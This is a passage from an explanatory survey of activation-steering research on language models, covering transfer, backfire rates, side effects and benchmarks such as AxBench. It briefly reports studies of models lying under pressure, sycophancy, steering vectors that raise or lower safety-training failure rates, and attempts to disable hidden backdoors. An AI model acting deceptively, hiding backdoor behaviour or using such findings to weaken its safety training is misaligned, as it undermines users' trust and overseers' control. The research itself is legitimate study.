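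Vectors transferred better where the unsteered model already behaved similarly under the two prompts. The rank correlation between the gap in average $m$ without steering and relative steerability was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. The gap was a better predictor of whether the two settings gave vectors pointing the same way (−0.63 and −0.86). Tan and colleagues see a problem here, because people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do. That doesn't quite follow, because the correlation concerns the difference between two prompts, and a model may lack a behaviour equally under both. The worry is better founded where the new prompt itself changes the behaviour, for example when a user presses for what the vector is meant to suppress.

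Datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.769 in distribution and 0.586 out of distribution. The ranking was also similar in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B, which the researchers added for the in-distribution comparison. This makes it less likely that the differences between behaviours are specific to Llama 2. Still, the detailed results come from two chat models that are now old, and from multiple-choice questions, which can give different results from written answers. They also cover only CAA, with the vector added at a single token position.

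### Tests since 2025

Later tests repeat much of this pattern, but the clearest count of inputs that steering moves the wrong way again comes from Llama 2. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets of the same kind. At strength 1, about a third of all questions moved the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across datasets. They built the vectors from seven types of prompt, with and without instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. All seven types had a positive average effect and none was clearly best, so the failures don't come from one poor choice of training prompt. They link the differences between datasets to how well the contrastive pairs agree on a direction.

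*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (Becker, Chu and Lao, 2026) gives a rougher figure for slightly newer models. The researchers tested four Llama models, the newest from the Llama 3.2 series, on ten model-written datasets. Their method tries several steering strengths on each prompt and checks the effect of each, which should make failures rarer than with a fixed strength. It improved the logit difference on just over 77 percent of prompts and failed to do so on the rest. This is minor evidence, because the researchers were promoting their own method and the figure combines results from Llama 2 and the newer models.

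Average steering effects replicate well on newer models. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied CAA to the seven behaviours of the original paper on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Raj chose the layer and strength on one set of questions, then tested them unchanged on others. Across 109 settings, the average gain in the probability of the intended answer was 0.125 on the first set and 0.124 on the second, and the rank correlation between the two sets was 0.945. Random vectors of the same length had an average effect of about 0.001. This is strong evidence that the average effects are real and repeatable. But Raj doesn't give the share of questions that backfire, and steering could still backfire consistently on some questions while the average stays stable.

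Raj also tried a harder kind of transfer, applying sycophancy vectors built on questions about language-processing research to political questions, and vice versa. Four models, two directions of transfer, and steering towards both more and less sycophancy gave 16 combinations. The average effect had the intended sign in 14 of them and was statistically distinguishable from zero in nine. Where a vector had a clear effect on its own topic, a median of 46.5 percent of that effect carried over to the other topic.

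Some losses were much larger. On Llama 2, steering against sycophancy had an effect of 0.132 on research questions and 0.008 on political ones. On Llama 3.1, a vector built on political questions had a larger effect on research questions (0.085) than on political ones (0.032). Hallucination vectors transferred more reliably. In seven of eight combinations, they had a clear effect in the intended direction on TruthfulQA, which Raj hadn't used to build or tune them. So a vector that works in distribution often keeps some effect on a new topic, but its original strength is a poor predictor of how much.

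Transfer is also uneven in the most recent models tested. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tests vectors meant to make Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 acknowledge in their written reasoning that a cue in the prompt influenced them. On the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, steering worked consistently on only one dataset, the science questions of GPQA, where vectors built from any of the datasets were effective. Tan's group had concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset, but they drew each vector and its test questions from the same dataset. In the Qwen test, success depended more on the test questions than on the questions used to build the vector.

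## What multiple-choice tests leave out

The results on the 40 datasets come from questions with two lettered answers. People who use a steered chatbot read what it writes, often over several turns, and also rely on it for unrelated tasks. In tests on text the model wrote, CAA's effects on Llama 2 were often small. In later tests of more methods, stronger steering usually made the model worse at something else.

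### From one letter to a whole answer

The probability that a model writes a particular answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. In logarithms,

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is an answer of $n$ tokens. A multiple-choice test measures one such term, the one for the letter. CAA also builds its vector from activations at the letter, a position that doesn't exist in ordinary writing. In a written answer, the vector has to influence many terms, and so do the words already on the page. If a model steered towards short-sightedness happens to begin by saying it would rather wait, the rest of the answer will probably defend waiting. The model can also avoid the choice, as Llama 2 did when it replied that it could not change its tone without authorisation.

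Pres and colleagues, who reported that reply in October 2024, proposed four requirements for testing steering. Researchers should test a vector in a context like the one where they intend to use it. They should look at the probabilities behind the text as well as the text itself. They should use a score that allows comparisons between behaviours. Counting wedding-related words doesn't allow this, because there is no comparable word list for corrigibility. Finally, they should compare the result with an informative baseline, especially on prompts where the unsteered model doesn't already show the behaviour.

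Their own test used 50 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours. GPT-4 wrote the continuations, some showing the behaviour and others its opposite. The researchers measured the log-likelihood that Llama 2 7B Chat assigned to each continuation, with and without steering, instead of having it generate text. They rescaled these values to compare behaviours, then averaged the change over the continuations where the unsteered model had most room to improve, which were the least likely of those showing the behaviour and the most likely of those showing its opposite. For CAA, they used the original paper's vectors at layer 13 with a strength of 2. The table gives the results for the quarter of continuations with most room to improve.

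| Method and target | Rise in continuations showing the target | Fall in continuations opposing it |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-Time Intervention, truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| CAA, less hallucination | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| CAA, more hallucination | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| CAA, corrigibility | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| CAA, short-sightedness | −0.02 | 0.05 |

No CAA vector raised the score of the target continuations by more than 0.03, even when the researchers included half or three quarters of the continuations. The vectors for corrigibility and short-sightedness made the target continuations slightly less likely. In the original multiple-choice test, which used the larger Llama 2 13B Chat, the corrigibility vector had raised the average probability of the target answer by 0.26. The ratio of the two results doesn't show how much smaller the effect became, because the new scores are rescaled log-likelihoods and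 the old ones are probabilities. Pres's group concluded only that CAA performs worse than previously reported.

The falls in the last column are weaker evidence of success than they look, because steering that disturbs the model may make all fluent text less likely, including text that opposes the target. The short-sightedness vector made both kinds of continuation less likely and widened the gap between them by only 0.03. The small rises may understate the effect of steering. GPT-4 wrote the continuations, so a steered Llama might express the behaviour in its own words without assigning GPT-4's words a higher probability, a mismatch the researchers acknowledge.

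### When the measures disagree

Scoring supplied text is easier than judging what a model writes, but the two methods can rank models differently. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested CAA vectors meant to reduce sycophancy on Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. A vector that merely makes the model contradict people would improve its answers to the first prompt and worsen its answers to the second. They therefore counted a vector as successful only if it improved answers when the user was wrong without substantially worsening them when the user was right.

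When the researchers scored each model's preference among complete answer choices, the Qwen vector succeeded and the DeepSeek vector failed. When they compared the likelihoods of correct and incorrect continuations, both vectors failed. They then had three people rate freely written answers. When the user was wrong, steering raised the share of DeepSeek's answers that gave the correct fact by 17 percentage points, with no substantial loss when the user was right. Qwen's share rose by less than 2 points, indistinguishable from no change. Neither method of scoring supplied text had identified DeepSeek as the model whose writing improved. This shows that a multiple-choice result can be wrong in both directions, though the test was small and a 64-token limit cut off almost every answer.

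Human raters are slow, so most studies of written answers use a model judge. In the same study, Luo and colleagues set 0.80 in advance as the minimum score for agreement between the judge and the human ratings, but the judge scored only 0.56. Errors are particularly likely when steering is strong. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) notes that high strengths often produce degenerate text, which a judge may score as the target behaviour, for example by counting nonsense as hallucination. To address this, the paper has the judge score more than the behaviour alone.

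### Longer answers and conversations

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the fuller tests of steering on written text, using Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The researchers gave each model a system prompt that made it dishonest about its own mistakes or dismissive towards people in distress, then tried to undo the effect by steering. A model judge scored the responses from 0 to 100 for honesty or compassion, and separately for coherence on the same scale. The researchers looked for the setting that produced the most honesty or compassion while keeping at least 90 percent of the normal model's coherence.

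They compared ordinary steering, which adds the same vector at every token, with two selective methods. Both use a probe to find the boundary $m$ between honest and dishonest activations along the steering direction $\hat v$. If $\rho$ is an activation's position along that direction, one of the methods applies the rule

$$h' = \begin{cases} h + (s - \rho)\,\hat v & \text{if } \rho < m \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

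where $s$ is a position well inside the honest range. The other moves each dishonest activation across the boundary in proportion to its distance from it. Both leave activations alone if they are already on the honest side.

On Llama, all three methods worked in single answers, scoring 62 to 77 for honesty, 71 to 78 for compassion and 87 to 95 for coherence. They differed in how well they preserved other abilities. Ordinary steering lowered scores on MMLU and on two tests of written answers, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, even at the strength the researchers had selected. The method that moves activations in proportion to their distance preserved these abilities best. The method in the formula damaged them on Llama when steering for honesty, because activations from neutral prompts often fell on or below the boundary, so the rule changed them too.

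Herbster and colleagues then had the steered model talk to an unsteered copy of itself playing the user, for five turns about a concealed failure or ten turns of emotional support. The target behaviour persisted with every method. With ordinary steering, however, the model increasingly repeated its own sentences and phrases, and its coherence declined in the longer conversations. A test of single answers would not have shown either change. Unsteered models also repeat themselves as a conversation gets longer, but less.

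The same honesty vector also worked in settings quite unlike the one that produced it, at least with the selective methods. On MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, the Llama model's honesty score rose from 53.6 percent to 81.2 percent with one method and 75.5 percent with the other. In *Among Us*, a game in which impostors lie to the other players, steering the impostors raised their opponents' win rate from 49 percent to 95 and 80 percent. The game result is harder to interpret because opponents also win when impostors play badly, and the method with the larger gain had damaged Llama's general abilities. The MASK result is good evidence that steering can have large effects on what a model writes.

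### Damage away from the target

A vector's effect on its target gives no information about its effect on anything else. For a small push, the change in any quantity $q$ that the model computes from an activation is approximately

$$\Delta q \approx \lambda\, \nabla q \cdot v$$

where $\nabla q$ is the direction in which $q$ rises fastest. Each ability has its own such direction. In the invented example with the vector (2, 1), the logit difference was twice the first number minus the second, so steering raised it by 3. If the margin by which the model prefers the right answer in arithmetic were the first number minus three times the second, the same push would lower that margin by 1. Only a test of arithmetic would reveal it.

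Researchers were already trying to reduce such losses in June 2024. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) discuss applying a steering vector only to prompts that a classifier flags as a possible problem. If the classifier flags a harmless prompt by mistake, steering can still lower the model's performance. They therefore first trained the model to keep its steered output on harmless prompts close to what it would be without the vector. This reduced the side effects and kept the benefits, but it requires changing the model's weights, which steering was supposed to make unnecessary.

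Steering one behaviour can also change others. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affects the others in three open models. Side effects were common, and often steering behaviour A changed B but steering B did not change A. The similarity between two behaviours was therefore a poor guide to whether steering one would affect the other. However, the researchers could predict the direction of many side effects from the unsteered model's activations, which would help developers decide what to test. Safety is an obvious thing to test, because Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that vectors for traits not explicitly tied to refusal could change how often six models' safety training failed, raising the rate by up to 57 percentage points or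 lowering it by up to 50.

The broadest comparison of effects and side effects is the October 2026 test suite by Yang and colleagues. They steered two Gemma 2 models towards 500 concepts and measured changes in fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, social bias, truthfulness and the handling of harmful requests. AXBENCH's combined score covers only the concept itself, fluency and relevance. The table shows the changes in three ratings, each out of 2, for the 2-billion-parameter model on English prompts.

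| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed instruction | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR (learned steering at all layers) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Vector trained by gradient descent | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

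Difference in means produced more of the concept, but relevance and fluency each fell by nearly as much as the concept gained. A-PSR, which adjusts its strength at each token, produced more of the concept than any prompt but reduced relevance over four times as much as the better one. Some loss of relevance is unavoidable, because an answer that brings in an unrelated concept usually strays from the question. Outside English, most methods kept their effect on the concept, but relevance fell further than in English for 11 of 13 methods, and fluency fell further for nine.

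The researchers also put eleven kinds of damage on a common scale and averaged them. By this measure, no steering method on either model produced more of the concept than the better prompt without also causing more damage. Steering may still suit a developer who needs a very strong effect, which A-PSR can produce at an average loss of 0.11 on the smaller model and 0.12 on the larger. The average weights all eleven measures equally, so someone who cares only about mathematics might rank the methods differently.

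As a side effect, weak steering sometimes improved abilities unrelated to the target, and reversing the vector removed the improvement or made those abilities worse. If steering only disrupted the model, both directions would probably do harm, so this suggests that the vectors overlap with other things the model represents.

### One strength, changing conditions

A developer usually has to choose one steering strength and keep it when the prompts change. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) followed this practice, using separate calibration questions to choose the strength for each method. It tested four methods on eight behaviours, using six models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 families. The prompt changes included adding a role description, rewriting the prompt template, translating the questions, and encoding them in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters,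 digits and a few symbols.

A method had to pass three checks, which the researchers call gates: control the behaviour on the original prompts, preserve accuracy on general tests, and keep enough of its score in the worst of the changed conditions. They report full results for CAA and Inference-Time Intervention steering towards refusal on four models. All eight combinations of method and model failed the control check. CAA preserved general accuracy on all four models, while Inference-Time Intervention did so on none. Only CAA on Gemma 7B passed the check for changed conditions.

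These verdicts sound worse than the measurements they are based on. The table shows the average probability of the target answer with CAA and the share of the steered score that remained in the worst condition.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Role added | New template | Base64 | Worst share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
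| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

CAA raised the target probability on every model, but it failed the control check because the check requires a high final score, a large enough improvement and stable results across questions, all at once. Base64 was the worst condition in every row, and for Inference-Time Intervention on all four models. Every Base64 score is close to 0.5, about what guessing between two answers would give. The models probably couldn't read the questions, and a vector can hardly steer an answer to a question the model doesn't understand. Gemma passed largely because its steered score started low and had less room to fall.

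The measure of what remains also leaves out the unsteered model, so a vector with no effect would keep its full score as long as the model's behaviour stayed the same. The milder changes are more informative, and their effects were mixed. On refusal, adding a role raised the target probability in three of the four models. On hallucination in Llama 2 7B Chat, adding a role lowered CAA's score from 0.78 to 0.67. The unsteered model scored 0.59 on the original prompts, so more than half of the gain from steering may have disappeared, but confirming this would require the unsteered score with the role added.

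Ding and colleagues present their benchmark as a test for deployment, but every question in it is multiple-choice, including those that measure general ability. It therefore can't show whether the steered models still wrote well.

That gap matters for disabling backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use steering to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They built a direction from six questions that Anthropic had used for a probe to detect such models, but steering along it worked no better than steering in random directions. As with the pleasantness directions on Llama 2, being useful for detection did not make a direction useful for steering. No single push disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking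 the model. A direction built from the trigger did better, but someone who has downloaded a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger.

Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. For example, if steering raised from 0.1 to 1 percent the chance that any one token derails the text, the change would be hard to notice in a test that needs a single letter. But in an answer of 200 tokens, the probability of at least one derailment would rise from 18 to 87 percent, assuming the chances are independent.

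### What a sufficient test would contain

A sufficient test would use prompts and conversation lengths like those the developer expects in practice. It would score the model's written responses separately for the target behaviour, relevance and fluency, and compare a sample of any model judge's ratings with human ones. The researchers would choose the layer and strength using separate prompts, then keep them fixed during the test. They would report the share of inputs on which steering shifts the behaviour in the wrong direction. The test would also include cases where the target behaviour is inappropriate, such as disagreeing with a user who is right.

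Each condition would also need to be compared with the unsteered model, with a good prompt, and with random vectors, which some safety assessments use. The random vectors should disturb the model as much as the real one does. Luo and colleagues matched them by how much they changed the model's output on neutral text, and found that random vectors produced an average of 26.5 percent of the real vector's effect on sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. A study that compared the real vector only with the unsteered model would have attributed that share of the effect to the vector's direction.

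Tests of general ability should include written tasks, and tests of safety should cover more than the behaviour the vector targets. Before concluding that steering has failed, researchers should check that their test can detect success, for instance by trying it on a vector with a known effect. The suite by Yang and colleagues comes closest to meeting these standards. It includes written answers, prompts, a shuffled comparison vector and a wide range of side effects. But it scores only single replies, and its targets are mostly topics and styles from a list of SAE labels, rather than behaviours such as honesty or refusal.

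## AxBench: steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues at Stanford published in January 2025, is the source of the concepts and the three ratings for written answers in the suite by Yang and colleagues. Earlier papers had compared steering with prompts or fine-tuning on a few behaviours at a time. AxBench made the comparison on hundreds of concepts, using text the models wrote. Prompting averaged 0.894 on a scale from 0 to 2, far above difference in means (0.239) and SAEs (0.165). Researchers have since built interventions that outscore prompts on the same models, but most of these do considerably more than add one fixed vector.

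### Concepts, examples and strengths

The concepts are descriptions of SAE components in Google's Gemma 2 models. A language model wrote the descriptions for Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing such components. Wu and colleagues drew 500 concepts for each of layers 10 and 20 in the 2-billion-parameter model and layers 20 and 31 in the 9-billion-parameter model. The model must answer an ordinary instruction while bringing in a concept that is usually unrelated to it, such as terms related to apple trees.

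AxBench provides 144 training examples for each concept. Half are answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept. The other half are Gemma's unsteered answers to other instructions, and AxBench reuses these answers for every concept. The two halves therefore differ in author and instruction as well as in the concept, unlike the contrastive pairs in CAA, so a difference in means can reflect all three.

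AxBench tested steering on ten instructions per concept from AlpacaEval, a public set of user requests. The model wrote up to 128 tokens for each instruction at each of 14 steering strengths. For each concept, the researchers chose the best strength on five instructions and scored it on the other five. Prompting and fine-tuning have no strength setting, so the researchers gave them a single attempt. For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction for each concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request.

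Wu and colleagues also introduced a method of their own, ReFT-r1, which learns one vector $w$ for both detecting a concept and producing it. In training, each token $j$ gets a detection score, $\max(0,\, h_j \cdot w)$. The method averages the $k$ largest scores in the text and uses that average as the steering strength:

$$h_i \mapsto h_i + \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top } k} \max(0,\, h_j \cdot w)\right) w$$

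Training adjusts $w$ to make the example answers more probable and penalizes detection scores outside the top $k$. The user can then apply $w$ like any other steering vector, at a strength they pick.

### How the score treats a bad answer

AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the concept, relevance and fluency ratings for each answer, and only then averages over answers. In this invented example, a method has produced five test answers for one concept:

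| Answer | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.94 |

Answer 2 leaves out the concept and answer 5 ignores the instruction, so both score zero. Averaging the ratings first and then taking the harmonic mean of 1.4, 1.4 and 1.6 would give 1.46. Averaging first never gives a lower score and usually gives a higher one, because a strong concept rating in one answer can make up for the concept's absence in another. At least one later paper seems to have used this method.

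### Steering and detection results

Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects the concepts in existing text. They measured the probability that a method gives a higher detection score to a text with the concept than to a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Some of the texts without the concept are difficult cases that use a related word in a different sense. The table shows steering scores at layer 20 of each model, then average steering and detection scores over all four layers.

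| Method | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B | Steering, average | Detection, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | – | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE component with the given label | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.165 | 0.695 |
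| SAE component that detects best | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Vector trained by gradient descent | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.912 |

Full fine-tuning took a lot of compute, so its score covers only 20 concepts on the smaller model. LoReFT came a close second to prompting on that model. Wu and colleagues classify LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it is a kind of steering, because it keeps the weights fixed and trains small changes to the activations at four layers.

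Difference in means averaged 0.239, the score it would get if 12 percent of its answers were perfect and the rest scored zero. It must have failed on most answers or done poorly on nearly all of them. It beat the SAE on 58.7 percent of concepts, counting ties as half, which is less often than the averages suggest. Prompting beat the SAE on 94.5 percent.

Prompting improved much more with the larger model than difference in means did. Its score rose from about 0.7 to 1.07, while difference in means scored 0.297 and 0.178 at the two layers of the smaller model and 0.322 and 0.158 at those of the larger one. Increasing the strength of any steering method made its answers less relevant, so a developer could not match prompting by steering more strongly.

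### Why detecting a concept differs from producing it

Difference in means had the highest detection score, although its lead over the linear probe and ReFT-r1 was not statistically significant. A direction can detect a concept if texts with the concept lie further along it than other texts. To steer the model, the later layers must also use that direction to compute the model's output.

The contrast is sharpest for the probe, and part of the reason is how probes weigh evidence. Suppose that the numbers in an activation vary independently, with roughly bell-shaped distributions that have the same spread with and without the concept. The best linear probe then gives the $j$-th number a weight proportional to

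$$w_j \propto \frac{d_j}{s_j^2}$$

where $d_j$ is the difference in means for that number and $s_j^2$ is its variance. In an invented case, the concept raises the first number by 2 and the second by 0.2, and their variances are 4 and 0.04. Each difference is one standard deviation, so the two numbers are equally useful for detection. The difference in means is (2, 0.2), which points mainly along the first number, while the probe's weights are proportional to (0.5, 5), which point mainly along the second. If the later layers use only the first number to bring the concept into the text, a push of a given length along the probe's direction has a tenth of the effect.

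That helps explain why the probe steers worse than difference in means, but not why difference in means did so badly. One clue is that a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 on detection. The texts with the concept were therefore easy to recognise from their vocabulary, and a direction that detects those words in a text won't necessarily make the model write them.

Choosing a direction for its detection score doesn't solve the problem either. When Wu and colleagues picked the SAE component that best detected each concept in the training examples, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering fell slightly. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests steering on image models, similarly finds that simple statistical methods can detect a concept less accurately than trained classifiers and still give truer directions for it when the data are clean.

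### Was the comparison fair?

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the Neuronpedia labels often describe particular words and miss broader ideas, and that this partly explains the poor SAE results. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tried better labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic, and looked for SAE components active mainly in posts with a particular tag. They dropped rare tags, as well as components predicted to have little influence on the output, then kept the 50 best matches.

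On Gemma 2 9B, these components steered about as well at several of the sites as Wu's LoRA baseline, which scored about 0.6. Wu's SAE components had scored below 0.2. As a check, Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random components under their original labels and got results much like Wu's. The components they had selected did better than random ones even when both kept their original labels, so both the choice of components and the wording of their labels lowered AxBench's SAE scores.

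Jørgensen and Hansen's full title says that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". Their SAEs beat Wu's published score for difference in means but not prompting, which improved with the new labels, possibly because simpler labels are easier for a model to follow. Their test was also easier in one respect, because they kept the components that matched a topic well, whereas AxBench requires every method to produce each concept on a fixed list. A developer who needs a particular concept may find no component that matches it well.

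The judge is another possible source of error. Its instructions are to rate how clearly the concept is present, regardless of grammar or coherence. An answer that mentions apple trees in every sentence therefore scores well, but one that the concept influences subtly may not. Wu and colleagues had five people rate 30 answers each. The judge's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.58, and the people's ratings correlated with one another at 0.57, so the judge was about as reliable as an additional person, but the people themselves agreed only moderately. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that fitted the concept but received a concept rating of 0. In a small trial with students, they saw no clear sign that the judge favoured one method over another.

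A vector can also get a high concept rating when its effect is narrow. *MAxBench* (2026), which extends AxBench, notes that adding a vector often made a model repeat the same few members of a category. For example, steering towards European capitals might produce only Paris. *MAxBench* therefore adds a diversity rating. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that when relevance and fluency each had to be rated at least 1 out of 2, no method lost more than a tenth of its advantage over the unsteered model. When the minimum was raised above 1.2, the losses grew quickly and were greatest for the methods with the strongest effects.

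None of this suggests that prompting leads because of the judge's scoring. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) reports a later run of AxBench in which prompts on Gemma 2 2B averaged only 0.74 for the concept but 1.77 for relevance. A judge that overvalues explicit mentions of the concept would raise scores for strong steering more than for such prompts.

The use of a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to write the prompts doesn't explain prompting's lead either, because the same model wrote the example answers that the other methods learned from. In tests by Yang and colleagues, even a fixed one-sentence prompt with only the concept filled in had more than twice the effect of difference in means. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting may seem an unfair baseline because developers train these models to follow instructions. That matters for a scientific comparison of representations,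 but it gives a developer choosing between methods no reason to discount prompting's lead.

### RePS: a vector trained on preferences

AxBench's restriction to two fairly small models was a more serious limitation. Several of the same researchers addressed it in May 2025, when they introduced a training method called Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS). Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained vectors on pairs of answers to the same instruction $x$, an answer $y^c$ with the concept and an answer $y$ without it. Training increases the advantage of the first over the second when the vector $w$ is added at strength $\alpha$:

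$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta}{|y^c|}\log P(y^c \mid x;\ h + \alpha w) \;-\; \frac{1}{|y|}\log P(y \mid x;\ h + \alpha w)$$

Dividing by the number of tokens, $|y^c|$ or $|y|$, stops longer answers from counting more. The factor $\beta$ is at least 1, and it is larger when the unsteered model considers the answer with the concept much less likely than the other one. A second term works in the opposite direction. It removes from the activation whatever points along $w$,

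$$h \mapsto h - \frac{\max(0,\, h \cdot w)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

and rewards the model for preferring the ordinary answer. The same vector therefore learns both to produce the concept and to suppress it.

The table compares prompting with a single steering vector, trained either by RePS or by the usual method of making the example answers more probable. The tests on the two Gemma 3 models cover 100 concepts and allow much longer answers, so their scores aren't comparable with those for Gemma 2.

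| Model and layer | Prompting | Vector, RePS | Vector, usual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.756 | 0.663 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.606 | 0.568 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.892 | 0.788 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.624 | 0.580 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.486 | 1.230 | 1.219 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.547 | 1.269 | 1.228 |

The RePS vector beat prompting at layer 10 of the smallest model. At layer 20 of both Gemma 2 models, and on both Gemma 3 models, it reached 82 or 83 percent of prompting's score, so it came no closer to prompting on the larger models. Google DeepMind's trial on the much larger Gemini 1.5 gives no reason to expect that a larger model would help, since steering vectors there lost their advantage over prompts with many examples.

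The last column shows that the low score for trained vectors in the original AxBench was largely a result of poor training. In that benchmark, a vector trained to make the example answers more probable scored 0.026 on average, the worst result of all. Wu, Yu and colleagues used essentially the same objective on the same models and got between 0.568 and 0.788. They varied the steering strength at random during training, which they say made training much more stable, and they tried 72 combinations of settings for each method. Difference in means has no such training to improve, so its low score is harder to dismiss.

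### "Steer Like the LLM": imitating a prompt

In May 2026, Heyman and Vandeputte of Nokia Bell Labs modelled steering on prompting in *Steer Like the LLM*. They took answers written under a steering prompt and ran each one through the model twice, with and without that prompt. Because the answer's words are the same both times, the difference in activations at each token is the prompt's effect on that token. This effect was large for some tokens and almost zero for others, whereas a fixed vector pushes every token equally hard.

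They therefore made the strength depend on the token's own activation $h_i$:

$$h_i \mapsto h_i + \alpha\,\max(0,\ h_i \cdot u + b)\; z$$

Here $z$ is the steering direction, $u$ and $b$ determine how strongly to push each token, and $\alpha$ is the overall strength. In the most successful version, training adjusts $z$, $u$ and $b$ to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the activations the prompt produces. When applied at every layer, this method is called A-PSR, and it produced more of the concept than any prompt in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

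On AxBench, A-PSR scored 0.871 on Gemma 2 2B and 1.120 on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. Its higher scores on both models came from expressing the concept more strongly, but on the 2B model its answers were noticeably less relevant.

Simpler versions of Heyman and Vandeputte's method show which parts of it mattered. One version used fixed vectors at every layer, trained to imitate the prompt but applied with equal strength to every token. It scored 0.783 on the smaller model, ahead of prompting, and 1.053 on the larger, just behind prompting. A single fixed vector at layer 20 scored only 0.311 on the smaller model but 0.903 on the larger, almost three times the score of difference in means. Varying that vector's strength by token made almost no difference on the larger model (0.900). A fixed vector can therefore do much better than AxBench suggested, but how to train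 it depends on the model.

The method also works on behaviours other than mentioning a topic. Heyman and Vandeputte steered three Llama and Qwen models towards evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas. They adjusted the steering strength until the output was as coherent as prompted output, then had a model rate out of 100 how strongly the text showed the trait.

| Model | Difference in means | A-PSR | Prompting |
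|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.9 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 34.8 | 83.9 | 71.6 |

The lead over prompting was negligible on the two Llama models but clear on Qwen. Formatting instructions, such as answering in a given number of sections, were harder, and no version of the method consistently beat prompting. On Gemma 2 9B, the best version followed 71.9 percent of these instructions, compared with 85.7 percent for prompting. Some of the instructions contain a number that changes from one request to the next, and a single learned direction can't represent that change.

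### Which method leads in late 2026

The highest scores under AxBench's original scoring seem to belong to FLAS, which Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, also introduced in May 2026. In place of a vector, FLAS uses an additional network that reads a description of the concept and moves each activation in three small steps, recomputing the direction every time:

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{3}\, v\!\left(h_k,\ \tfrac{kT}{3},\ c\right), \qquad k = 0, 1, 2$$

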